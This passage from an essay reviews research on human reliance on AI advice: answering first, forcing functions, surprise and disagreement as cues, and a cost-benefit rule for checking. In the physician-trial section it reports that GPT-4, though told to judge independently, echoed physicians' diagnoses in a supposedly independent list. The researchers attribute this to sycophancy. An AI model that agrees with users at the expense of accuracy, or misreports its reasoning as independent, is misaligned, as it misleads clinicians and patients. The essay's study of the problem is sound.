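Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. An image-recognition system, not a language model, gave a confidence score for every finding, and a red triangle marked scores of 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and triangles together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a full set of diagnoses, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's assessments and could revise their answers.

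Radiologists who saw the AI's assessments from the start reported 71% of the findings it had flagged, compared with 65% among those who answered first. A six-point gap between two such small groups is weak evidence, but the 60% threshold allows a better test. The AI was almost equally confident about findings just below and just above the threshold, but only those above it had a triangle. In the group that saw the AI first, the share of findings reported rose from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it. In the group that answered first, it rose from 25% to 40%. The eight radiologists in that second group changed very few diagnoses after seeing the triangles, so most of their rise probably reflects real differences between the findings. The rise was 13 points larger in the group that saw the AI first, and this difference is a better estimate of the triangle's influence.

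Anchoring was much weaker for flagged findings that would need immediate care (67% and 65% in the two groups) than for the rest (76% and 65%). Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings.

The order made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 91% with the AI first and 90% with the radiologist first. The AI alone reached 94%. On the findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who answered first did better when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and worse when it was right (94% compared with 96%). These differences are small, but they fit with the idea that answering first makes people less influenced by the AI, whether or not it is right.

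### Physicians using a language model

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with a language model in a randomised trial of 70 US physicians. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Other physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

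In the AI-first group, 27 physicians could use a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed or Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot, and then kept or revised them. The AI-first group scored 85% on average. The AI-second group scored 75% before consulting the chatbot and 82% afterwards.

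The three-point difference between 85% and 82% could easily be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference. The chatbot alone scored close to 90%, so physicians who stayed near its answers usually did well. The AI-first group's higher score therefore doesn't show that anchoring is harmless. The groups also differed in more than order. The AI-second group automatically received a written comparison of their answers with the chatbot's, while the AI-first group could choose whether to see one. The 2026 journal version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, describes the results as hypothesis-generating.

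The physicians revised their answers far more than the radiologists had. After the AI-second group consulted the chatbot, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Fourteen of these physicians typed nothing beyond the required case and answers, but all 14 changed something. The radiologists had changed their diagnosis in only about 5% of the cases where it differed from the AI's. The physicians may have revised more partly because the written comparison showed them where they and the chatbot disagreed and included criticisms of each diagnosis, whereas the radiologists saw only numbers and triangles. The tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure, but the physicians' revisions show that people who answer first can still change their answers after seeing the AI's.

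In the trial, the physician's answers also influenced GPT-4's, a problem peculiar to chatbots. GPT-4 was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it didn't do so reliably. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the chatbot's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the chatbot had not seen them. Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. The chatbot may therefore repeat a physician's wrong diagnosis as if it had reached it independently.

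Ruth can avoid this by writing her answer on paper and leaving it out of the chat until the chatbot has answered. Some physicians in the AI-second group similarly pasted in only the case, which the researchers counted as a departure from the procedure.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

Requiring people to answer first is a cognitive forcing function, an interface feature that makes them think before accepting an AI answer. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" can prompt a doctor to reconsider a first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online workers.

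Participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that had fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. On a quarter of the meals it overlooked the ingredient that mattered and proposed replacing another one. Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice, which came with an explanation and sometimes a statement of confidence, with three forcing functions:

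- With a required first answer, participants chose both ingredients alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their choices. The researchers hoped that people would want to know why the AI disagreed with them.
- With a delay, participants waited 30 seconds while a message told them that the AI was processing the image. They might form their own hypothesis in that time, although nothing stopped them from looking out of the window.
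- With advice on request, the suggestion stayed hidden until participants clicked a button. This is the lightest of the three, because anyone can click at once.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people with a forcing function followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people with ordinary advice. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those with ordinary advice. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing functions recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so their experiment supports making people pause in some way but doesn't show that requiring a first answer is better than a delay or a button.

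Other evidence suggests that a button does little by itself. Shaw and Nave's participants also had to open the chat before they saw any advice, and in Study 1 they still followed about 80% of the wrong answers. The kind of help people ask for may matter more. Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, cite trials by Liu and colleagues in which 61% of the people with access to an AI used it mainly to get solutions, while 27% used it for hints and clarification. Compared with a test at the start, the solution-seekers later did worse on their own and the hint-seekers did better. People chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as motivation. Still, someone who asks for a hint has to produce the answer herself, so asking for hints is a mild form of answering first.

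Buçinca and colleagues also found a trade-off between performance and liking. Participants who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. On average, however, participants rated the forcing functions as more complex than ordinary advice, but not as significantly harder to work with, less trustworthy or less appealing.

When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the rate of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition. Among people low in need for cognition, the rise from 3% to 6% was too small to be reliable. Both groups got better at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The people who enjoyed thinking less were therefore nearly as good at catching the AI's mistake, but less likely to go on to find the best replacement.

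### Questioning the AI's plan

AI tools now often show their plan for a task, so people can question the plan as well as the finished answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts of this kind with 214 people who reviewed five pieces of AI-assisted writing, including a summary of product reviews and a set of reorganised meeting minutes. GPT-4o had produced a plan and a draft for each task, and the researchers had planted mistakes in three of the plans that carried over into the drafts.

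Participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready both were for use. In response to prompts, one group then chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI must have assumed in proposing it. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the plan and draft again and wrote feedback on them.

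People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered the what-if questions accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was the only statistically significant difference in overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance most effectively, but it did not reduce overreliance significantly compared with no prompt.

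Their statistical model reverses two patterns in the raw data, which makes the result harder to interpret. In the raw data, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback, but in the model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, its odds of accurate feedback were less than half those of the control group. Feedback was also more accurate on sound work than on flawed work in the raw data, while the model shows the opposite. An outcome coded backwards would explain both reversals, and the model's results would then favour the assumptions prompt, but this is only a guess. For now, the experiment is weak evidence for either prompt.

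The prompts didn't significantly change how demanding people found the work. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, although the people who answered them let the most mistakes through. Helpfulness ratings are therefore a poor basis for choosing a prompt. The timing may also have limited the prompts' effect, because participants had already read and rated the whole draft. A prompt shown with the plan, before any draft, would be closer to answering first.

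### What answering first costs

Answering first seems to add little time. The radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image whichever order they used. The physicians who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, on top of about ten and a half minutes, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the procedure throughout, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

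Radiologists who answered first found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. They also agreed less that it made them faster, with a rating of 2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.2. This makes sense, because considering the AI's answer after finishing their own is extra work. People who feel this way may stop consulting the AI, or stop answering first.

The larger drawback of answering first is that people reject good advice because they are attached to a poor first answer. The radiologists' figures give a rough estimate of how often the rejected advice was right. A finding is either present or absent, so when a radiologist and the AI disagree, one of them must be right. Radiologists who answered first still disagreed with the AI on 11% of findings in the end, and the AI was four points more accurate overall. The AI must therefore have been right in about two-thirds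 of these disagreements, judged by the majority view of other radiologists. Yet the radiologists had revised their answers in only about one in twenty disagreements.

The meal experiment shows a similar loss. Across all the meals, people with forcing functions found the right ingredient 57% of the time, and people with ordinary advice 56%. The 19-point advantage of forcing functions on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong should have produced an overall lead of almost five points. The lead was only about one point, so people with forcing functions must have done worse on the meals where the AI was right. Working backwards gives about 67% on those meals, compared with 72% for people with ordinary advice. These estimates are approximate because they come from rounded and statistically adjusted averages.

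So whether answering first improves accuracy depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose 100 students attempt a puzzle that half of them can solve alone, and the chatbot's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. If they all copy the chatbot, their score equals its accuracy. Now suppose they answer first, and whenever exactly one of the two answers is right, 80% of them end up with it.

| Student's first answer | Chatbot's answer | Right in the end, chatbot 50% accurate | Right in the end, chatbot 90% accurate |
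|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 25 of 25 | 45 of 45 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 of 25 | 36 of 45 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 of 25 | 4 of 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| All students | | 65 of 100 | 85 of 100 |

Answering first raises the score from 50 to 65 with the weaker chatbot but lowers it from 90 to 85 with the better one, although the students judge equally well in both cases. With the better chatbot, they have only five wrong answers to catch and 45 right ones they might reject. At these made-up rates, answering first makes no difference to the score when the chatbot is right 80% of the time. The stronger the AI, the more selective people have to be about rejecting its answers before answering first improves their accuracy, though they may still want to do it for practice or to keep a record of their own view.

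### When the first answer is an empty ritual

A required first answer is easy to fake. If the chatbot unlocks only after Ruth types a number, she can type 1, read the chatbot's answer and copy it. She has technically answered first, but she has no reasoning of her own to compare with the chatbot's answer.

A quick first answer can be a sign that someone typed a placeholder, although it may also come from someone who knows the puzzle. Accuracy is a better sign. If people working alone solve nearly half of the puzzles, as in Study 1, but similar people who know that a chatbot is coming get only 20% right on their first attempt, many of them aren't really trying. We would also expect people who type placeholders to switch to the chatbot's answer almost every time, whether it is right or wrong.

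Consulting the AI can become a formality. Someone answers carefully, then glances at the AI's output because the procedure requires it. In the records, this looks like a reasonable first answer, a very short look at the advice and hardly any revisions. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study came close to this pattern. Those who answered first often spent little time on the AI's assessments, and disagreement seems to have bothered them less. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% among those who had seen the AI first. The study included few radiologists, so these rates are uncertain, but they suggest that people who answer first don't always treat a disagreement with the AI as a reason for doubt.

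The design of the form can also hide whether people who answer first are actually making a judgement. The radiologists' screen started with a likelihood of 0% and the answer "no" for every finding, and about three-quarters of the likelihood estimates stayed at 0%. Many of these were probably real judgements, since only about 7% of the findings were present. But the data don't show whether a radiologist looked for a finding and ruled it out or never considered it. A form that starts blank would at least require radiologists to enter each answer.

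## What makes people stop and check: difficulty, surprise and disagreement

Requiring people to answer first makes everyone pause, including those who would rather not. Without that requirement, something in the consultation itself has to make a person hesitate. Shaw and Nave suggest that people hesitate when an output is hard to process or unexpected, and that they treat fluent, confident outputs as authoritative and examine them less.

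None of their experiments tested either trigger. The chatbot always answered in the same confident style, and the researchers did not record what participants expected it to say. The evidence has to come from older research on when people rethink an answer and newer experiments that changed how an AI presents its answers.

### The feeling that an answer is right

If people think fast by default and slowly only sometimes, they need a cue for when to switch. The psychologist Valerie Thompson calls this cue the feeling of rightness. The conference abstract *INSTINCT VS REASON* divides an intuition into two parts, the answer itself (such as 100 for the widget puzzle) and a judgement of how right it feels. The weaker the feeling, the more likely the person is to deliberate.

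To study when people stop and check, researchers can ask them for a quick first answer and a rating of how right it feels, then give them unlimited time to reconsider. In *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness*, Wang and Thompson summarise results from several kinds of reasoning problem, in which people with a stronger feeling of rightness spent less time rethinking and changed their answers less often.

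*Using metacognitive cues to infer others' thinking* explains that the feeling that an answer is right depends partly on how quickly and easily it comes to mind. Ease is a reasonable guide when easy answers are usually correct, but it fails on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) puzzles, which bring an easy but wrong answer to mind.

Ruth can get an answer from a chatbot with almost no effort, whether the answer is right or wrong. If she mistakes that ease for a sign of correctness, she will feel less need to check. That may help explain why, in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people with AI advice rarely admitted that they didn't know.

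### Hard-to-read print

The best-known evidence that difficulty makes people think comes from an experiment Adam Alter and colleagues published in 2007. They gave 40 Princeton students the three original CRT puzzles, either in clear print or in a faint, hard-to-read font. Students with the hard-to-read version solved 2.45 puzzles on average, compared with 1.90 for the others. Alter and colleagues proposed that the students mistook the difficulty of reading the puzzles for difficulty in the puzzles themselves, and so thought harder.

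The result appeared in bestselling books, including Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, but it did not hold up. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering 7,367 people. Participants solved an average of 1.43 puzzles with clear print and 1.42 with hard-to-read print. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer puzzles to 0.05 more with hard-to-read print, so even its upper end is a gain of less than two percentage points per puzzle.

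The original difference came entirely from the widget puzzle. Sixteen of the 20 students with hard-to-read print solved it, compared with four of the 20 with clear print. But about half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students solved the puzzle, so the clear-print group seems to have done unusually badly by chance. Meyer and colleagues calculate that the original result would not have been statistically significant with a typical clear-print group.

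Alter and colleagues later suggested that hard-to-read print helps only people who can solve the puzzles once they think harder. Meyer and colleagues tested this in 2,145 people who solved all three puzzles after a hint that the tempting answers were wrong. Before the hint, these people had averaged 2.46 correct answers with clear print and 2.45 with hard-to-read print. In *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020) also found no benefit, regardless of people's skill with numbers.

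Hard-to-read print slowed people down a little. In the four experiments that recorded time, people typically took 53 seconds with it and 50 with clear print. They may have spent the extra three seconds simply reading. Meyer and colleagues also consider whether people used the time to justify their first answer. That would explain why they took longer without doing better, although another experiment measured people's pupils and found no sign of extra mental effort. Since either explanation could account for the delay, taking longer isn't evidence that people checked their answers.

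All these experiments made the puzzle hard to read, whereas Shaw and Nave's claim is about the AI's answer. Unlike a badly printed puzzle, a badly printed answer could make Ruth suspicious of the chatbot. But chatbots usually produce clean text, and these failures give little reason to expect that making the text harder to read would help.

### Conflict between two answers

Difficult print affects every line of a page, so it doesn't help the reader find which line is wrong. A contradiction in the content is more useful because it narrows the search. If Ruth thinks the answer is 100 and then notices that each machine needs five minutes to make its one widget, she knows that the two ideas can't both be right and where to look for the mistake.

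Wim De Neys and other researchers study whether people notice such conflicts in their own thinking. They compare puzzles whose tempting answer is wrong with similar ones whose tempting answer is correct. People who give the tempting answer when it is wrong are often slower and less confident than people who give it when it is correct. Those who answer wrongly seem to sense a problem, even if they can't say what it is.

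This doubt may be too vague to act on. Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) report seven studies in which people who deliberated knew both the correct answer and the tempting one, while people who relied on intuition knew only the tempting one. The two lines of research are compatible if intuitive thinkers feel some unease but have no second answer in mind. A chatbot could provide that second answer. When Ruth has written 100 and the chatbot gives 5, she has two different answers to reconcile.

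People sometimes miss a conflict altogether, and those who notice one may still resolve it badly, using the extra time to defend their first answer. A useful cue therefore has to get people's attention and help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Few experiments with AI measure whether a cue does both.

### Contradictions and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. Participants treated contradictions as a sign that ChatGPT was unreliable and looked for sources to check its claims.

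The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw one prepared response from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some responses gave only the answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources or both. The last column of the table gives the follow-rate gap.

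| What Theta provided | Followed correct answers | Followed wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

People followed Theta more often when it explained its answers, whether it was right or wrong. Answers without explanations made people suspicious, and 28 participants said they had rejected such answers. But this suspicion was poorly targeted, because leaving out the explanation reduced how often people followed correct answers by 11 points and wrong answers by only about five.

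*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also reports that explanations increased reliance, but much of the increase was in reliance on wrong predictions. People who saw explanations therefore seemed worse at telling correct predictions from wrong ones than people who saw only the prediction. This result was exploratory, and the raw figures from Kim and colleagues suggest the opposite. The two studies agree only that adding an explanation does not reliably make people more sceptical of errors.

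Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues prepared for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Another said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs.

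People followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. For wrong answers with no explanation, the average was about 73%, so a contradictory explanation was about as persuasive as none. Some people probably didn't notice the contradiction. Noticing the one about Brazil requires comparing two numbers with a fraction, and readers looking only for a yes or no may skip the numbers.

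This comparison is weaker than the others, because the contradictions occurred naturally in only three explanations and those questions may have differed in other ways. None of the explanations for correct answers contradicted themselves, so we don't know how often people would reject a correct answer because of a careless contradiction in its explanation.

The evidence on sources is stronger because the researchers assigned them at random. When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources led people to follow correct answers more often, by about six points, and wrong answers less often, by ten. Sources also added about 30 seconds to the time people spent on wrong answers but only 11 seconds on correct ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that some people found a conflict between a source and Theta's answer and took time to resolve it. In written comments, 45 participants said they had not followed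 Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources.

However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a source, and when sources were available, people clicked on at least one only about a quarter of the time. The links also raised people's confidence in their answers, even when Theta was wrong. Some participants said that just having links made an answer more credible. Links can therefore prompt some people to check and reassure others who never open them. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, so the benefit might disappear with irrelevant or invented ones.

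### Hedges, delays and slips

A chatbot can also express uncertainty. Kim and colleagues note that in earlier studies only some ways of doing this helped people rely on AI appropriately.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) randomly assigned 210 people to one of five conditions, with about 42 in each. They worked with an AI on a placement task and judged whether its placements were correct. Decision quality was best when the AI hedged its messages or when people could see the board for themselves. People who received generic messages accepted almost everything.

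Participants rated the collaboration least smooth in the two conditions where they made the best decisions, and smoothest with generic messages. They also thought the AI had understood the helper in the task less well when it hedged (3.24 out of 5, compared with 4.08 for generic messages). These ratings are consistent with Shaw and Nave's claim about disfluency, but a hedge can also help people identify which messages to doubt. The visible board had a similar effect without any hedging, which suggests that useful information mattered more than the feeling of difficulty.

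This also suggests that if a chatbot ends every answer with the same warning that it can make mistakes, the warning won't help Ruth decide which answers to check. It helps her only if it appears more often, or in stronger words, when the chatbot is likely to be wrong.

People can take a slow response as a sign of uncertainty or careful thought. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) made 240 people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each GPT-4o response to begin. Participants used the model for creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, or for advice, such as improving an email to a friend.

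Participants rated the responses as more thoughtful after waiting 9 seconds (6.09 out of 7) or 20 seconds (6.11) than after 2 seconds (5.76). They also rated responses as more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. Trust ratings did not differ reliably, and the delay had no significant effect on how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the AI's text. Tan and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, since most of the tasks had no single correct answer.

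Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 thought the AI was deliberating or processing. Only five mentioned using the time themselves, for example to plan their next question. People may therefore take a slow answer as a sign that the AI thought carefully, without thinking more themselves.

Shaw and Nave cite earlier research in which people used an algorithm less after seeing it make an error. This reaction is sensible if visible slips, such as a wrong date or a misspelt name, tend to occur alongside wrong answers. If the chatbot describes Ruth's puzzle as having six machines, it has misread the question and its answer is probably worthless, but Ruth would learn little about its arithmetic from a misspelling of "widget". The absence of slips is also weak evidence that an answer is right, because a chatbot can write a wrong answer in perfect English.

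### When the surprising answer is correct

The clearest surprise for Ruth in the widget puzzle would be a chatbot answer that differs from her own. Physicians in Everett and colleagues' study often revised their diagnoses after a chatbot disagreed with them, but radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study rarely did, so disagreement doesn't always lead people to reconsider. When it does, their original answer may have been correct.

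Shaw and Nave's data are poorly suited to testing whether surprise leads people to check. Their chatbot's wrong answers were always the intuitive ones, so someone who expected the intuitive answer, such as 100, would be surprised only by the correct one. If surprise leads people to check, many of the checks in these experiments were of correct answers. People followed correct answers at a high rate, but follow rates don't distinguish checking an answer from copying it, so there could have been a lot of surprise-driven checking or none.

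We can estimate how often surprise would have pointed to an error. Suppose a puzzle has only two plausible answers, a person's own answer is right with probability *a*, the AI's is right with probability *c*, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The AI is the one at fault in this share of disagreements:

*a*(1 − *c*) / [*a*(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *a*)]

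This is more than half only if the person is more accurate than the AI (*a* > *c*). The table applies the formula to three cases. The first uses the accuracy of people who worked alone in Study 1 and a chatbot that is right half the time, and assumes that all their errors were the tempting answer.

| Person right | AI right | AI wrong when they disagree | AI wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
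| 45.8% | 50% | 46% | 54% |
| 45.8% | 90% | 9% | 12% |
| 80% | 90% | 31% | 3% |

In the first two cases, the AI is slightly more likely to be wrong when it agrees with the person. On puzzles that most people get wrong, people therefore have more reason to doubt an answer they expected than one that surprises them. In the third case, people usually know the answer, so disagreement is a useful warning, raising the chance that the AI is wrong from 10% to 31%. The AI is still right in more than two-thirds of the disagreements, so it makes sense to check its answer before rejecting it.

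Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If people and chatbots make the same mistakes, perhaps because chatbots learn from people's writing, agreement is less reassuring than the table suggests.

Kim and colleagues' experiment has a similar problem, which also makes it useful for understanding surprise. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. Participants who saw only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was correct (first row of the earlier table). They also decided faster when it was wrong (about 53 seconds, compared with 63) and felt more confident. Kim and colleagues conclude that participants found the wrong answers more plausible, and attribute this to the choice of questions.

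These results give some support to half of Shaw and Nave's claim. People spent longer on the less plausible answers, as they would if surprise makes people stop. But those answers were the correct ones, and people rejected them more often. Participants saw only the answer and could not look up the facts, so they had little to check it against except their own intuition.

A better experiment would vary surprise and accuracy separately. The chatbot could sometimes give an unexpected wrong answer, such as 37 minutes for the widget puzzle. Other puzzles could have a correct answer that is also intuitive, such as how many widgets the five machines make in ten minutes. Participants would write down the answer they expect before seeing the chatbot's. If surprise prompts checking, they should take longer over surprising answers, whether correct or wrong. They should reject only the wrong ones if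 the checking works.

### Answers people don't want

An answer can be unwelcome without being surprising. If Ruth asks a chatbot whether her essay is ready to hand in, she may suspect that it isn't and still hope for a yes. People tend to examine unwelcome conclusions more closely than welcome ones, a tendency psychologists call motivated scepticism.

In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez used a fake medical test to show that people check unwelcome results more. They told students that a strip of paper dipped in saliva would show whether they had an enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Some students believed this meant they were healthy, while others believed it meant they had the deficiency. The second group waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

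This behaviour can be rational, because a student who feels well has some reason to find a deficiency unlikely, and it makes sense to ask for more evidence of an unlikely result. The bad news was probably both unwelcome and unexpected, which makes it hard for researchers to separate the two effects. The same problem often arises when a chatbot disagrees with its user, because people usually believe their own answers and also want them to be right.

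The extra scrutiny can improve a decision, since Ruth may discover that the chatbot's criticism of her essay is mistaken. But she won't look as hard at its praise. Suppose the chatbot makes five favourable comments and five critical ones, with one mistake in each group. If Ruth checks only the critical comments, she can catch at most one of the two mistakes and will come away with too high an opinion of her essay. Sycophancy makes this worse, because more of the chatbot's mistakes are then in the favourable comments, which she is least likely to check.

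### A rejected correct answer and an accepted error

The CRT also includes a puzzle about a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48. On what day did it cover half the lake? Suppose Ruth expects the answer to be 24, and the chatbot says 47. This looks absurd to her, so she stops to check it, reasoning that half the lake should take half the time. She decides the chatbot is wrong and writes 24.

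Surprise made Ruth stop and think, but she only checked the answer with the same intuition that had made 47 look wrong. If she had started from the patch's daily doubling, she would have seen that if it covers half the lake on day 47, it covers the whole lake on day 48.

She then asks about the widgets. The chatbot answers 100 minutes and explains: "Each machine makes one widget in five minutes. The number of machines and widgets rises in proportion, so the time rises in proportion too." Ruth expected 100, the explanation reads well, and she writes the answer down within a few seconds.

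The first sentence of the chatbot's explanation implies the correct answer, five minutes, and so contradicts the answer the chatbot gave. Ruth could have noticed this whatever she expected the answer to be, and with less effort than she spent on the lily pads, but nothing about the answer prompted her to check.

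## Deciding whether a check is worth its cost

Ruth could check every answer a chatbot gives her, but that would use up much of the time the chatbot saves. Whether a check is worth making depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how well the check works and how much harm a mistake would do.

### A rule for when to check

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot when her bus leaves. If she turns up at the wrong time, she loses an hour. She can look up the timetable in two minutes, although she might read the wrong column or find an old version. Her decision depends on five quantities:

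- *q* is the chance that the chatbot's answer is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that the check catches and corrects a wrong answer.
- *a* is the chance that the check makes her reject a right answer.
- *L* is the loss from a wrong result.
- *c* is the cost of checking, in the same units as *L*.

If Ruth doesn't check, she loses *qL* on average. If she does check, she pays *c* and can still end up with the wrong time, either because she misses an error or because she rejects a right answer. Her average loss is then *c* + *q*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *q*)*aL*. Checking is better when this is smaller than *qL*, which simplifies to:

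*q·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *q*)·*a·L*

A check is worth doing when the loss it prevents is greater than the time it takes plus the harm it does when it leads the user to reject a right answer.

Let *L* be 60 minutes, *c* 2 minutes, *d* 0.8 and *a* 0.02. Checking then saves time on average if 48*q* is more than 2 + 1.2(1 − *q*), which means *q* must be above about 6.5%. Close to that threshold, it makes little difference whether Ruth checks. Checking saves her 1.7 minutes on average if the chatbot gets 10% of bus times wrong, but adds 1.7 minutes if it gets 3% wrong.

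Solving the rule for *q* gives a threshold of (*c*/*L* + *a*) / (*d* + *a*). The table shows how the threshold changes with the other quantities.

| Situation | *d* | *a* | *L* (minutes) | *c* (minutes) | Check once *q* passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's bus | 0.8 | 0.02 | 60 | 2 | 6.5% |
| A mistake costs little | 0.8 | 0.02 | 10 | 2 | 27% |
| A mistake costs ten hours | 0.8 | 0.02 | 600 | 2 | 2.8% |
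| The check is slow | 0.8 | 0.02 | 60 | 20 | 43% |
| Ruth only asks herself whether the answer sounds right | 0.3 | 0.2 | 60 | 0.25 | 41% |

The check in the last row takes only 15 seconds but is rarely worth making, because it misses most errors and rejects a fifth of the right answers. False rejections also limit how far the threshold can fall when the stakes are high. With *d* at 0.8 and *a* at 0.02, it stays above 2.4% however large *L* becomes. Someone who uses this check on an AI that is wrong 1% of the time will introduce more errors than they correct.

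The rule assumes that a wrong result is equally bad however it came about. That is true of a missed bus, but people who have to answer for their decisions may be blamed more for some mistakes than for others. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) works through the case of radiologists who use AI to look for cancer. In its illustrative numbers, a missed cancer costs the clinic 10 units. If the radiologist would have found the cancer without the AI, there is an 80% chance that a review discovers this and the clinic loses another 30 units through blame and lawsuits. Following the AI into such a mistake therefore costs 34 units on average, compared with 10 for rejecting a correct AI warning about a cancer she would have missed anyway. With these numbers, a radiologist has reason to check and override the AI more than her patients' health requires.

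*q* is usually the hardest quantity to estimate. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people carry their beliefs about an AI from one task to the next, revise them only partly with experience, and delegate according to both those beliefs and the AI's actual accuracy. So Ruth may trust a chatbot about bus times because it was good at geometry.

An AI can display its own uncertainty to help people estimate *q*, but the effect depends on the format. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants reported relying on the AI more with one format than with no uncertainty display. With another format, which showed uncertainty about the output as a whole, they did less outside checking when the AI was right than when it was wrong. That pattern fits the rule, since checking a right answer can only waste time or do harm.

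### Is surrender irrational?

In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, people scored 45.8% alone, 71.0% with access to a chatbot that was right, and 31.5% with access to one that was wrong. If the chatbot is right in a share *r* of cases, people with access average 71.0*r* + 31.5(1 − *r*) per cent, so access improves average accuracy once *r* passes about 36%. The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, so access raised average accuracy to roughly 51%, despite the wrong answers that people copied.

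Someone who copied every answer would need a chatbot that was right 45.8% of the time to break even. The observed threshold is lower because participants rejected more of the wrong answers than of the correct ones.

The calculation assumes above all that people rely on the chatbot in the same way however reliable it is. They would probably stop consulting one that they knew was wrong two-thirds of the time. If it were almost always right, they would probably follow it more and catch fewer of its errors. These changes matter most near the break-even point. They matter less when the chatbot is right 95% of the time, because even people who copy all its answers will get 95% right. The calculation also assumes that the people and puzzles stay the same and that the chatbot keeps making the same tempting mistakes. It counts only accuracy, so it ignores time saved and anything people fail to learn.

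The 36% figure also varies. The same calculation for Study 3 gives 31% for the control group and 53% for participants with incentives and feedback. The second group did much better alone, so they needed a more accurate chatbot to benefit from access. Shaw and Nave report that, with a chatbot that was right half the time, this group averaged 63.3% with access and 64.2% on the baseline puzzle, so access gave them no advantage.

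These break-even points compare having a chatbot with not having one. Judging whether people should have checked its answers more often requires the cost-benefit rule. Participants without incentives gained little from a right answer beyond the satisfaction of solving the puzzle, so they lost almost nothing by copying. Suppose instead that a right answer earns the 20 cents paid in Study 3 and a check takes 30 seconds, with *d* at 0.8 and *a* at 0.02. If the chatbot is wrong half the time, participants earn an average of 7.8 cents from each check, or about $9.40 an hour, before counting the lottery. But someone who believes the chatbot is wrong only 5% of the time expects to earn about 50 cents an hour from checking.

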